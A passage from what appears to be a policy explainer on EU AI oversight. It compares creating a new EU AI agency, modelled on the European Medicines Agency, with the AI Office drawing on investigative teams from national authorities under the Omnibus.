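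Setting up a new EU agency would be slow, however. The Commission proposed an EU authority against money laundering in July 2021, which is due to begin supervising financial firms directly in 2028. After a similar delay, an AI agency would start work on models very different from today's. It would also need specialists, but it could not simply offer them much higher pay than the Commission does, because EU agencies generally follow the same staff rules.

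The EU courts also limit how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency, so the Commission would probably keep the power to recall a model. Drug approval already works this way, with the European Medicines Agency assessing a new drug and the Commission deciding whether to authorise it. Experts from national regulators do much of the assessment for the whole EU, so the 27 member states don't each have to repeat it.

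The AI Office could adopt part of this method without waiting for an agency. The Omnibus lets the Office appoint experts and investigative teams from national authorities for the systems it supervises, if those authorities agree. For example, a team from the Dutch data protection authority could examine a hiring tool sold by a model's developer and share its findings with the other member states.
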